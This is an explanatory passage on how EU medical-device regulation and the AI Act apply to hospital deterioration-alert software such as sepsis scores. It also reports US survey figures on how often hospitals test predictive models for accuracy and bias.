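Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, which will often be true of a deterioration alert. The manufacturer must provide a clinical evaluation, but for software this need not include a randomised trial. Hospitals may build and use their own software under lighter rules if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

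The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk systems, which generally include AI software that needs independent assessment as a medical device. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep technical records and design the software so that people can oversee it. Hospitals that use it must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and monitor how it works.

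As adopted, the Act was to apply these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028, so buyers should check the date in the current text. Bakumenko and colleagues describe the Act as deliberately general. For example, it requires accuracy and robustness but sets no minimum AUC or maximum calibration error for a sepsis score.

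### How many hospitals test their models?

Because regulators leave so much to hospitals, hospitals' own testing matters. The best-known figures come from a 2023 national survey of US hospitals, which Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, mostly supplied by the company behind their electronic record. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested at least some of them for accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias.

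The figures are three years old, and testing may have become more common since then. They are also self-reported, and a hospital could truthfully answer yes after calculating a single AUC that included predictions made after treatment.

Hospitals that built their own models, belonged to a larger group or had higher profit margins were more likely to test the models they used. A small independent hospital that bought its score is therefore less likely to have checked it, and probably has fewer spare staff to answer false alarms.
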